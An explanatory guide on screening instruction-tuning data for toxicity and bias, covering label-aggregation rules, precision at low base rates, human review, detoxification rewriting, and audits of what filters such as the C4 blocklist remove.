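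The drawback is that a dataset can pass even if it includes no non-binary people or insults all those it includes. The word counter in *BOLD* would also treat a story about a non-binary person referred to as "they" as neutral, like a text about nobody in particular. Adding a third version of each swapped prompt, with an explicitly non-binary person, would show whether the model treats that person differently. For single responses, the rubric can require the model to use the pronouns given in the prompt. If a user writes that their sibling goes by "they" and the response says "she", the labeler should flag it, even though "she" would be acceptable for a character the model invented.

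## Deciding which responses to keep, rewrite or remove

A response can have three labels that disagree, but the developer must still either train on it or leave it out. The developer needs a rule for combining the labels, and must then decide what to do with the responses the rule selects.

### Three rules on eight responses

Suppose three annotators label eight responses. The responses and labels are invented.

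| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against a coworker | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Alliterative insult, as requested | Flag | Flag | – |
| Sneering review of a beginner's code | Flag | – | Flag |
| Villain's insult in a story | Flag | – | – |
| Definition of a swear word | – | Flag | – |
| Remark that Asian students never need help with math | – | – | Flag |
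| Soup recipe | – | – | – |
| Cover letter | – | – | – |

Removal on any flag deletes six of the eight. A majority vote deletes three, and removal only on unanimous flags deletes just the threat.

Removing a response if any labeler flags it makes sense when missing a bad one would do serious damage, but this rule gets stricter with every labeler added. If each labeler wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses, independently of the others, three labelers will together flag 14% and ten will flag 40%. Requiring every labeler to flag a response before removing it has the opposite problem, because one lenient or careless labeler can keep any response in the dataset. A majority vote is less sensitive to the number of labelers, but it always discards the minority's view.

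The choice of rule matters more for screening than for comparing models. On one part of *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a safety benchmark for Korean culture, one judge alone counted 21.4% of attacks on the tested models as successful. Counting a flag from either of two judges raised this to 30.9%. The ranking of the models barely changed, but a developer who deleted flagged responses would delete 44% more under the second rule.

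### Giving the targeted group more weight

If annotator 3 is Asian and the other two aren't, a majority vote keeps the remark about Asian students even though the only annotator it describes objected to it. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge such text, because they would suffer the harm and know the most about it. But they are often a small part of the annotator pool, so the majority usually outvotes them. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on aging can differ from those of mostly young crowd workers.

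A weighted vote can correct for this. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_a w(a,t)\, P(y \mid x, a, t)$$

where $P(y \mid x, a, t)$ is the predicted probability that annotators from group $a$ would give text $x$ about group $t$ the label $y$. The weights $w(a,t)$ sum to 1 for each targeted group. Equal weights treat all groups alike, and a weight of 1 where $a = t$ lets the targeted group decide alone. In the small table, any weight above one half for annotator 3 would remove the remark about Asian students.

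Giving more weight to annotators from the targeted group can lead to fewer removals. In ModelCitizens, outsiders often flagged posts about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people that members of those groups considered benign, so this weighting would keep some of those posts. The developer needs enough annotators from each group to use it, and still needs a rule that doesn't depend on group membership for the many responses that target no group.

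Gupta and colleagues tested their model on social media posts, with four racial groups. Its recall was 70% for the Black group and 53% for the Asian group. This 17-point gap was smaller than the 23-point gap of a baseline modeled on Fleisig's method. All the reported results come from giving the targeted group the entire weight, so they don't show whether equal weights would have done better or worse. The model also depends on identifying whom a post is about. When it had to predict this from the text, its F1 score, averaged over groups, fell from 0.65 to 0.59.

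### Predicting each annotator's label

Few datasets have labels from every relevant group on every response. Several methods therefore train a model on individual annotators' labels and use it to predict how particular people would label a new response.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained such a model on the Kumar data. It predicts each annotator's rating from the text, the annotator's background and what it has learned from that person's other ratings. The developer then specifies a jury of, say, twelve people, six of them women and four of them Black. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages:

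$$v(x) = \operatorname{median}_j \left( \frac{1}{12} \sum_{i \in J_j} \hat{r}_i(x) \right)$$

Here $\hat{r}_i(x)$ is the predicted rating of annotator $i$, and $J_j$ is the $j$-th jury. The system also shows how many juries would have decided differently, which helps a developer find responses that need a human decision.

Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset would have supplied, and their choices changed 14% of the classifications. This is a large effect, but it doesn't prove that the new decisions were better. The model mispredicted individual jurors' ratings by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. An error of 0.62 is still large because a rating of 1 already counts as toxic.

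Later findings differ on how much demographic information helps. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, combined attributes such as age, politics and education, and reached an F1 score of 0.645 at predicting individual labels in the Kumar data. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.486. Orlikowski and colleagues had earlier found no benefit on the same data from using one attribute at a time. Zhang and Çöltekin take the difference as evidence for combining attributes, but their comparison with the majority-label model exaggerates the benefit. Part of the gap arises because that model was trained on majority labels and scored on individual ones.

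The most relevant result for instruction data comes from Xu and colleagues, who compared their demographic model with jury learning and other methods on five datasets. Their model was the most accurate for every demographic group in the Kumar data, where jury learning did much worse. On DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations, the demographic model lost its advantage and a fine-tuned Llama model did best, so a demographic model may not improve a developer's screen.

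Models that predict annotators' ratings are useful for choosing which responses people should read. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sending text to human moderators when the predicted ratings vary widely. A predicted vote is a weaker basis for a final decision, because nobody from the group whose vote is predicted has read the response. Collecting annotators' personal details also raises privacy concerns. Fleisig's model improved as much from answers about people's online experiences and opinions as from their demographics, so a developer may be able to ask fewer sensitive questions.

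### Why most flags are wrong when toxicity is rare

However the labels are combined, the resulting screen makes errors, and their effect depends on the base rate. Take 100,000 responses of which 1% are toxic, and a screen with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 900 of the 1,000 toxic responses and 4,950 of the 99,000 acceptable ones. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $\pi$,

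$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{900}{900 + 4{,}950} \approx 15\%$$

Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise precision to 48%, whereas catching all 1,000 toxic responses would raise it to only 17%.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern at Pinterest. If 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half the flags wrong. They therefore tune their prompts to reduce false positives, as long as recall stays high enough.

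Combining several screens changes the result dramatically if their errors are independent. Three screens like the one above would give:

| Rule | Toxic responses flagged | Acceptable responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Any of three | 999 | 14,120 | 7% |
| Majority of three | 972 | 718 | 58% |
| All three | 729 | 12 | 98% |

Real screens tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them works less well than it would if their errors were independent. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared majority and unanimous voting by three cheap LLM judges on 1,000 proofs. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof, instead of a majority, raised precision by 11 points and lowered recall from 91% to 78%. If three equally good judges had missed sound proofs independently, recall would have fallen to about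 55%. The judges' decisions evidently overlapped a great deal, so requiring unanimity rejected fewer sound proofs, but their agreement was also weaker evidence that a proof was sound.

### Adding a human stage

The usual remedy for low precision is to have people read what the screen flags. In the example, they would read 5,850 responses instead of 100,000, which takes about 98 hours at one minute each. Suppose they recognize 90% of the toxic responses and mistake 5% of the acceptable ones for toxic. The final set for removal would contain 810 toxic responses and about 248 acceptable ones, for a precision of 77%.

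The assumption that reviewers wrongly confirm only 5% of acceptable responses as toxic is probably optimistic, because they see only the acceptable responses that the screen flagged. Dobi and colleagues report that the false positives their experts examined were rarely harmless and usually came close to breaking the policy. If the error rate were 15%, precision would be 52%.

A second stage can't recover toxic responses that the first one missed. Overall recall is now 81%, and 100 toxic responses remain among the 94,150 that nobody reviewed. Finding one of them by reading at random would take about 940 responses on average. Making the first stage more sensitive would require less reading for each toxic response found. If a lower threshold raised its recall to 98% and its false-positive rate to 10%, the original reviewers would read 10,880 responses, nearly twice as many as before, and remove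 882 toxic ones, an increase of 72.

The second stage can also be a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered pretraining data for dangerous knowledge rather than toxicity. One of its pipelines deleted any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, while another passed those documents to a classifier for the final decision. A classifier is useful after a first stage that matches words, because it can keep a medical article or the definition of a slur that the first stage flagged.

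People can also label examples before the screen runs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that volunteers labeled a representative subset of the Apertus instruction data, which the developers used to evaluate and calibrate candidate classifiers. The chosen classifier then labeled the whole dataset. This improves the choice of classifier and threshold, but nobody corrects the classifier's individual mistakes, so it works best when the final classifier has few false positives.

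### Correcting the estimated toxicity rate

The screen in the example flags 5.85% of responses, almost six times the true toxicity rate. A developer who knows its error rates can correct the figure with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from medical testing. If $m$ is the share flagged,

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{m - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.0585 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 1\%$$

The estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, $f$. It would be 1.6% if the developer assumed that $f$ was 4.5%, 0.4% if $f$ was 5.5%, and negative if $f$ was above 5.85%.

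Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. Suppose people have labeled $n_0$ acceptable and $n_1$ toxic responses to measure the error rates, and the screen has labeled $N$ others. The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{N} + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0} + \hat{\pi}^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{n_1}\right]$$

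With 1,000 acceptable and 100 toxic responses in the human-labeled set, an estimate of 1% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. Nearly all of that margin comes from the $n_0$ term, so extra labels should go to acceptable responses. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to decide how to divide labels between the two groups.

In this example, the developer would do better to ignore the screen and have people label 1,100 randomly chosen responses, which would give a margin of about 0.6 points. The correction is more useful when one set of human labels can serve several datasets. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of toxic responses changes, as long as the screen's error rates stay the same. The developer therefore has to check those rates on each kind of text.

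The correction also fails if the screen is too weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, $r - f$, is small. If the screen flags nothing, there is nothing to correct, as happened with one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026). That paper concludes that a flag rate near zero provides almost no information about the true rate.

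At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false-positive rate is 85% of the measured rate, so the raw 5.85% shouldn't be published without a correction.

### What to do with a flagged response

Deleting the whole pair takes the least work and ensures that the model won't train on any of it. Deletion works well when a response has nothing worth saving, and when most flags are correct. But at a precision of 15%, most of the deleted pairs are good data.

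Deleting only the response keeps the prompt, which may be hard to replace if a real user wrote it. The developer then has to generate a new response and screen it too. In a longer conversation, the user's later messages may refer to the deleted response, so the developer may have to cut the conversation at that point.

A refusal is a good replacement when the user asked for something the model should never provide, such as a usable bomb threat, because it gives the model an example of declining, which deletion doesn't. If the request was fine and only the answer was rude, replacing the answer with a refusal would train the model to turn down harmless requests. Someone who asked for a word to replace "stupid", for example, should get one. When a request is harmful, a developer should vary the refusals and answer any harmless part.

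Rewriting is best when the unwanted part can be separated from a useful answer. The message that called the user's brother a "lazy sod" could drop the insult and still encourage him to go running. Rewriting takes more work than deletion, and the new text can introduce errors or change the meaning. It is also pointless when the prompt asked for the unwanted content itself. If the prompt asked for an alliterative insult, a milder one may be an improvement, but a compliment would not answer it.

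Keeping a response and tagging it is the easiest action to reverse, because another developer can later apply a stricter or looser rule without labeling everything again. However, the model still learns from the tagged response, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use a label stored in a separate field.

### Rewriting toxic text, step by step

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite toxic text while trying to preserve its meaning. They developed the method on a collection of hate speech, not on instruction data. It works as follows:

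1. They fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the toxic texts so that it learns to favor toxic words.
2. They prompt a larger model, usually Qwen2.5-3B, to rewrite a text without the toxicity.
3. Before the larger model chooses each token, they compare the two models' probabilities. The difference, $\delta$, sets a strength $\alpha = \ln(1+\delta)/(1+\ln(1+\delta))$, which is between 0 and 1.
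4. They select the tokens that the toxic model favors most relative to the larger one. The number selected grows with $\alpha$. They lower the larger model's score for each selected token by $\alpha$ times the absolute value of the toxic model's score.
5. They generate three rewrites at each of six temperatures, which control how random the output is. This produces 18 candidates.
6. They keep the candidate with the highest value of $\lambda(1-t) + (1-\lambda)s$, where $t$ is its Detoxify score, $s$ is its similarity in meaning to the original, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

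Combining the prompt with lower scores for toxic words reduced toxicity much more than the prompt alone. When the rewriting used only a prompt, GPT-2 XL trained on the rewrites produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 48% of test prompts. Adding steps 3 and 4 reduced this to 26%. The added benefit nearly disappeared when a 7B model did the rewriting, so a developer with a strong modern model might need only the prompt and the ranking.

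A more toxic candidate can rank higher if its similarity is high enough. Suppose one candidate has a Detoxify toxicity score of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.70, and another has 0.20 and 0.92. The second ranks higher, by 0.86 to 0.84, although its toxicity score is ten times as high. It would be safer to reject candidates above a toxicity limit and then choose the most similar of the rest.

A more basic problem is that preserving the meaning of a hateful text can preserve the hatred. One published rewrite removes the swearing, but the narrator still feels uneasy whenever a Black man enters their bookshop. Shao and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to measure the toxicity of the trained models, so any hostility it can't detect would pass both checks. They acknowledge that their analysis of text quality lacks a systematic human evaluation. For instruction data, people should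 also check whether each rewrite still answers the prompt, because similarity to the old response doesn't measure that.

### Five levels from three judges

A tag can record how much the labelers disagreed as well as their verdict. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 745,641 responses to requests about images, using three guard models to label each response. Qwen3Guard used the labels safe, controversial and unsafe, while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 used only safe and unsafe, giving $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ possible combinations.

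To put these in order, the researchers ran the guards on two datasets that already had labels and calculated how often each combination went with an unsafe response. They then grouped the combinations into five levels:

| Level | Share of responses unsafe in the labeled datasets |
|---|---|
| Safe core (all three say safe) | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning, disputed | 29.8% |
| Boundary, uncertain | 48.5% |
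| Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core (all three say unsafe) | 96.6% |

Annotators broadly agreed with the order of the levels. When they compared two items at least two levels apart, they judged the higher-level item riskier 80% of the time. For neighboring levels, this fell to 62%. The items included images and requests as well as responses.

These percentages depend on the base rate, as Perspective's scores do. If half the responses in the labeled datasets were unsafe and only 1% of a developer's are, a unanimous unsafe verdict would be right about 22% of the time instead of 96.6%, assuming the guards' error rates stay the same. The developer would have to recalculate the percentages using human labels from the dataset being screened.

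The levels also measure the guards' agreement, not the severity of the harm. All three might flag a crude but harmless insult and disagree about a politely worded recipe for a poison. Reviewing only the responses that all three flag could therefore miss more harmful ones.

*SafeAtlas-VL* keeps the three original labels alongside the level, which makes the scheme more useful than a single score. A developer can use these labels to compute a majority vote, after deciding how to count "controversial", or to find every response that only one guard flagged. The developer can also use the five levels to choose responses for human review. Reviewers could read all the disputed responses and a sample from each unanimous level, and the developer could then base the deletion rule on the error rates they find.

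## Checking what the filter removed

A screen's overall error rates don't show which responses it gets wrong. In the example with 100,000 responses, the screen wrongly flagged 4,950 acceptable ones. If these errors were spread evenly across subjects, the developer would lose about 5% of the acceptable responses on each. If they were mostly in answers about gay relationships or Islam, the dataset could lose much of its material on those subjects with the same overall error rates.

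### Comparing groups, then reading samples

An audit begins with counts. The developer sorts all the responses, kept and removed, by topic, language, dialect and the groups they mention, and compares how often the screen flagged each kind. Suppose 800 of the 100,000 responses mention gay people:

| | Mention gay people | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 800 | 99,200 |
| Flagged | 160 (20%) | 5,690 (5.7%) |
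| Flagged and toxic | 16 | 884 |
| Acceptable but flagged | 144 of 784 (18%) | 4,806 of 98,216 (4.9%) |

The 20% flag rate could mean that the screen is at fault or that these responses contain more abuse than others, so someone has to read them to find out. In this invented case, readers find that only 16 of the 160 flagged responses are toxic and that the screen missed none. Its false-positive rate for this group is nearly four times the rate for everything else.

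Reading a random sample of the removed responses shows how many deletions were mistakes. Reading responses that scored just above and just below the threshold shows whether it is in the right place. If readers find both sets mostly acceptable, the developer can raise the threshold without letting in much toxicity. The sample should also include some responses from well below the threshold. Readers shouldn't know which side of the threshold a response came from. Some readers should be members of the groups concerned, who often judge such text differently from outsiders.

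Small samples produce gaps between groups by chance. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten languages in which a screen had the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 cases per language, the best and worst measured rates differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. To test an observed gap, they recommend shuffling the errors among the languages many times and counting how often a gap that large appears. If one group has a 20% error rate and the others have 10%, a developer needs about 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the worse rate is 15%, the developer needs about 800 per group.

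### Why a filter removes text about the people it should protect

Early versions of Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw itself reported this failure in 2018 and later ran a public competition on the problem.

The cause is usually the training data. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, explain that at most about 3% of tweets are harmful, so researchers who need examples search for abusive words and heated topics. Their datasets contain many insults aimed at gay people and few ordinary remarks by or about them. Suppose "gay" appears in 10% of toxic comments and 1% of acceptable ones. In a training set that is half toxic, 91% of the comments with the word are toxic, and a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity. In a dataset where 1% of comments are toxic,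 only 9% of the comments with the word would be toxic.

Dialect can have the same effect. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study of common hate speech datasets led by Maarten Sap. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators labeled fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect, so at least part of the error came from the human labels.

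More recent filters still make this mistake, though not for every dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) translated prompts for image generators into several dialects. One text filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of benign prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English. Another filter instead caught less of the toxic content when it was in dialect.

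If instruction data contains too few responses in a dialect to compare flag rates, a developer can write matched pairs that express the same content in two dialects. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used 35 pairs of short texts in standard and African American English, and compared the labels that 19 language models gave to the two versions. Any consistent difference within the pairs must come from the dialect.

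### The C4 blocklist

Dodge, Sap and colleagues audited C4, a collection of web pages for pretraining, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). C4's makers had removed every page that contained a word on a blocklist originally used to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocompletions. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

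They also measured which identity terms went with removal, using pointwise mutual information. For pages that mention a group $g$, this is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{removed} \mid g)}{P(\text{removed})}$$

The measure is zero if pages with a given term are removed at the average rate and positive if they are removed more often. Terms for sexual orientations had the highest values. In a hand-read sample of 50, 22% of the removed pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the removed pages with these words were offensive or sexual, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

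The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Part of this gap comes from how dialect was measured. The list includes the reclaimed form of a racial slur, and the dialect model classified pages partly by their vocabulary, so the same word could both mark a page as African American English and cause its removal. The figures also imply that pages in African American English made up only about 0.11% of the collection before filtering and 0.07% after it.

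### *What Are They Filtering Out?*

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared the C4 blocklist with later filters. They began by surveying 55 technical reports on English language models, and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of pretraining data:

| Approach | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia | BERT |
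| Document seeding | Choose pages by a rule, such as links upvoted on Reddit | GPT-3 |
| Quality filter | Drop pages too unlike a trusted collection | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a classifier labels toxic | OLMo |
| Rules | Drop text that contains listed words | T5 |
| URL blacklist | Drop listed websites | Falcon |
| Human review | Have people choose sites or label examples | BLOOM |
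| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini |

Their table also lists ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports don't mention a filter, though the developers may still have used one. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that reports have become vaguer over time and that few developers release their filtering code. They found only one notable attempt to check a filter's effect on minorities, in which the Dolma corpus developers tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

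Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each sample had about 103,000 English documents. Software found people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database, to get their gender and origin. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. "Post-colonial" is the paper's term for people of non-Western origin, and it includes minorities such as African Americans. The filters removed these shares of the mentions:

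| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
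| Quality filter based on Reddit links | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically increase women's underrepresentation. The direction is fairly consistent, but some gaps are tiny. For Perspective, the gap between Western women and Western men is about four mentions per sample. Even the C4 blocklist, which removed the most of these five filters, would lower women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The filter based on Reddit links would raise it to 24.7%.

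The kind of text removed matters more than these totals. For Western women, the occupation that filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which isn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. For men, the removed occupations resembled the original mix. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. A developer could test whether pornography explains the difference by comparing removal rates for men and women within one occupation. If filters also remove sentences about female politicians more often than those about male politicians, pornography is unlikely to be the reason.

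Reading a filter's matches can reveal simpler faults. "Married to" was among the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, which is meant to catch hate speech. A filter that uses this list would remove sentences that merely say who someone is married to.

The classifiers often flagged different sentences. Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of Perspective's sentences and FastText flagged 77%. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of FastText's sentences, although it flagged enough sentences overall to cover up to 81% of them. A developer who replaced profanity-check with FastText, or the reverse, would therefore change most of the sentences the filter removes.

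Quality filters were a poor substitute for word lists or classifiers because they removed a smaller share of the sentences those methods had flagged than of all sentences. The filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but only 9.5% of the flagged ones, and the other removed 45% and 31%. However, nobody checked by hand how much of the flagged text was harmful. The study also covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, so it can't show what happens to text about women, immigrants or gay people in general.

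### Guard models and two human readers

In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) searched for words for genders and regions as well as names, and added three guard models. All three models flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men, and sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 56.5% of sentences about women and 42.1% of those about men, and 68.3% of sentences about transgender people and 43.6% of those about cisgender people.

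These rates cover only sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had already flagged, so they don't show how much of all the text about each group a filter would remove. Suppose a word list flags 100 of 10,000 sentences about men and 50 of 10,000 about women, and a classifier flags another 100 about men and 20 about women. Among the flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 50% for men and 71% for women, although it flagged twice as many sentences about men. An audit should divide by all the sentences about each group in the dataset.

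In the follow-up, two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guard. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed. The students were also lenient. They recommended keeping an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it could make sex workers less visible, but the developer of a general assistant might reasonably delete it.

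The students' form is worth copying. It had three questions: whether to remove the text, what harm keeping it could cause, and what harm removing it could cause. Most screening forms leave out the last question, so annotators have no place to record that a response is the only good explanation of a subject.

### A fixed share or a fixed score

A developer can delete all text that scores above a set threshold, or delete a fixed percentage of the text, starting with the highest scores. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used the second method for their pretraining data in *Apertus*. In each of nine languages, they removed the 5% of documents that a toxicity classifier scored highest.

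Removing the same share of text from each language avoids the problem that scores mean different things in different languages. Sabadin and colleagues ran an open toxicity classifier on harmless test sentences that resemble hate speech. Its typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 would treat the two languages very differently.

However, toxicity isn't equally common in every language. If the true toxic share is $\pi$ and the quota $q$ is larger, then even a perfect classifier removes acceptable text, which makes up

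$$1 - \frac{\pi}{q}$$

of the deletions. With a 5% quota and 1% toxicity, that is 80%. In a language with 10% toxicity, the same quota leaves at least half the toxic text in place. A quota for a whole language also does nothing for dialects within it, since most of the 5% in English could come from one dialect.

The top 5% aren't necessarily the worst documents either. The Apertus developers trained their classifiers mainly on the PleIAs labels and counted any text with a total score above 0 as harmful, so a mild implied stereotype and a call for violence got the same label. The classifiers therefore rank documents by how likely they are to contain some harm, not by how serious it is.

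For instruction data, developers should usually set a separate threshold for each language, using labeled responses. They should measure missed toxicity as well as false positives, because the language with the lowest false positive rate can also have the most missed toxicity. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, the larger Qwen3Guard model flagged 19.9% of harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin script, its lowest rate in eleven languages, but it also missed 77.1% of implicit hate in Hindi, its highest rate.

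### How a gender-bias screen can remove discussion of sexism

A screen that flags stereotypes regardless of how the response uses them will flag an answer that explains why "women are bad at math" is false. It will also flag many answers about pay discrimination, the history of voting rights or how to reply to a sexist colleague. Sabadin and colleagues found this problem with hate speech. The smallest guard they tested flagged about 65% of counterspeech. They gave it the sentences as user prompts, and its policy covers much more than hate speech, so the rate for a purpose-built gender-bias screen could be quite different.

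To test for this, a developer can write pairs of responses that state the same stereotype, one agreeing with it and the other rejecting it. If the screen flags both, anything it flags on that subject needs human review before deletion.

Deleting responses that really are biased can also distort a dataset. In the invented set of 100 stories about engineers and nurses, 47 of the 96 characters with a gendered pronoun were women. If a screen deleted 20 stories about female nurses for stereotyping, women's share of these characters would fall from 49% to 36%. Rewriting those stories, or replacing them with stories about female engineers, would avoid this.

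### Evidence for instruction data, and the case for broad filtering

None of these studies audited responses that a screen had removed from an instruction-tuning dataset. The C4 audit, both studies led by Stranisci and the Apertus filter concern pretraining text. The 2019 dialect findings come from tweets, and the later tests used image prompts and sentences written for testing. The closest evidence from chatbot data comes from BeaverTails, which labelled harmless answers about taxi drivers and foxglove as unsafe.

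Errors involving identity terms seem likely to carry over to instruction data, because the same classifiers and guard models screen it and users often ask about social groups. Dialect errors may be less common, since chatbots mostly write standard English unless a user requests something else. But instruction datasets are small, so a few wrong deletions could remove most of what they contain on a subject. A set of 52,000 responses might have only a few on a subject before filtering, whereas a web corpus might still have thousands of pages on it afterward.

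There is still a good argument for filtering broadly when replacements are cheap. Let $c$ be the cost of losing an acceptable response and $h$ the cost of training on a toxic one. Deleting a response is worthwhile if its probability of being toxic is above

$$\frac{c}{c + h}$$

At the 15% precision in the earlier example, deleting every flagged response makes sense if keeping a toxic one does at least six times as much damage as losing an acceptable one. That is plausible when a model can write a replacement for a fraction of a cent. Some evidence from pretraining suggests that a model can lose a lot of text without much harm to its general abilities. Anthropic removed documents that scored high for dangerous knowledge and found no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, code and prose. But that filter had a different target, and general tests could miss a loss that affects only a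 few subjects.

The argument is weaker for real users' conversations and for languages with little data. The Apertus developers left most of their 1,811 languages unfiltered because text in them was scarce.

Even replacements that are easy to generate don't help if the same screen rejects them. Suppose the screen wrongly flags 18% of acceptable answers about gay people, and the developer generates new answers until one passes. The dataset will have the right number of answers, but the replacements will tend to avoid whatever words the screen reacts to. The developer should therefore compare the replacements with the deleted responses, and have a person approve some of the flagged responses so they can be restored unchanged.

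## Checking what filtering does to the trained model

Even a filter that correctly removes toxic and biased responses may change the trained model very little. A pretrained model has already learned insults and stereotypes from web text, and deleting a few hundred responses from its fine-tuning data won't undo that. Filtering can also have unwanted effects, such as worse answers on some subjects or refusals of harmless requests. To measure these effects, a developer has to train models with and without the filter and compare their outputs.

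Few researchers have checked how filtering instruction data affects the trained model. Most experiments filter pretraining data, which is a different intervention because it changes what the model learns before instruction tuning.

### A few unsafe examples in fine-tuning data

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behavior back to particular training examples. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples, such as a response explaining how to spread denial of the Rwandan genocide, into 10,000 ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset. They fine-tuned three models with and without the unsafe examples, then had GPT-4o score the models' responses to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of responses that scored 5, meaning that the model did exactly what was requested.

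| Source of the unsafe examples | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (97 examples) | 4.7% → 9.3% | 11.3% → 17.3% | 32.0% → 40.7% |
| XSTest-response (66) | 62.0% → 74.0% | 52.0% → 68.0% | 62.0% → 86.0% |
| JailbreakBench (70) | 33.3% → 38.7% | 47.3% → 52.7% | 56.0% → 60.0% |

The rate rose in all nine comparisons, although unsafe examples made up less than 1% of the data. That consistent direction is more convincing than any single figure, because the tests appear to have been small and the size of each rise is uncertain. The published percentages fit tests of 30 prompts (10 for XSTest-response) with five responses to each, so the rise from 32.0% to 40.7% would be an increase from 48 to 61 of 150 responses.

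Even a perfect filter could achieve little here, because in the same results Llama-3.1-8B fully complied with 32% of the ToxicChat requests when its fine-tuning data had no added unsafe examples.

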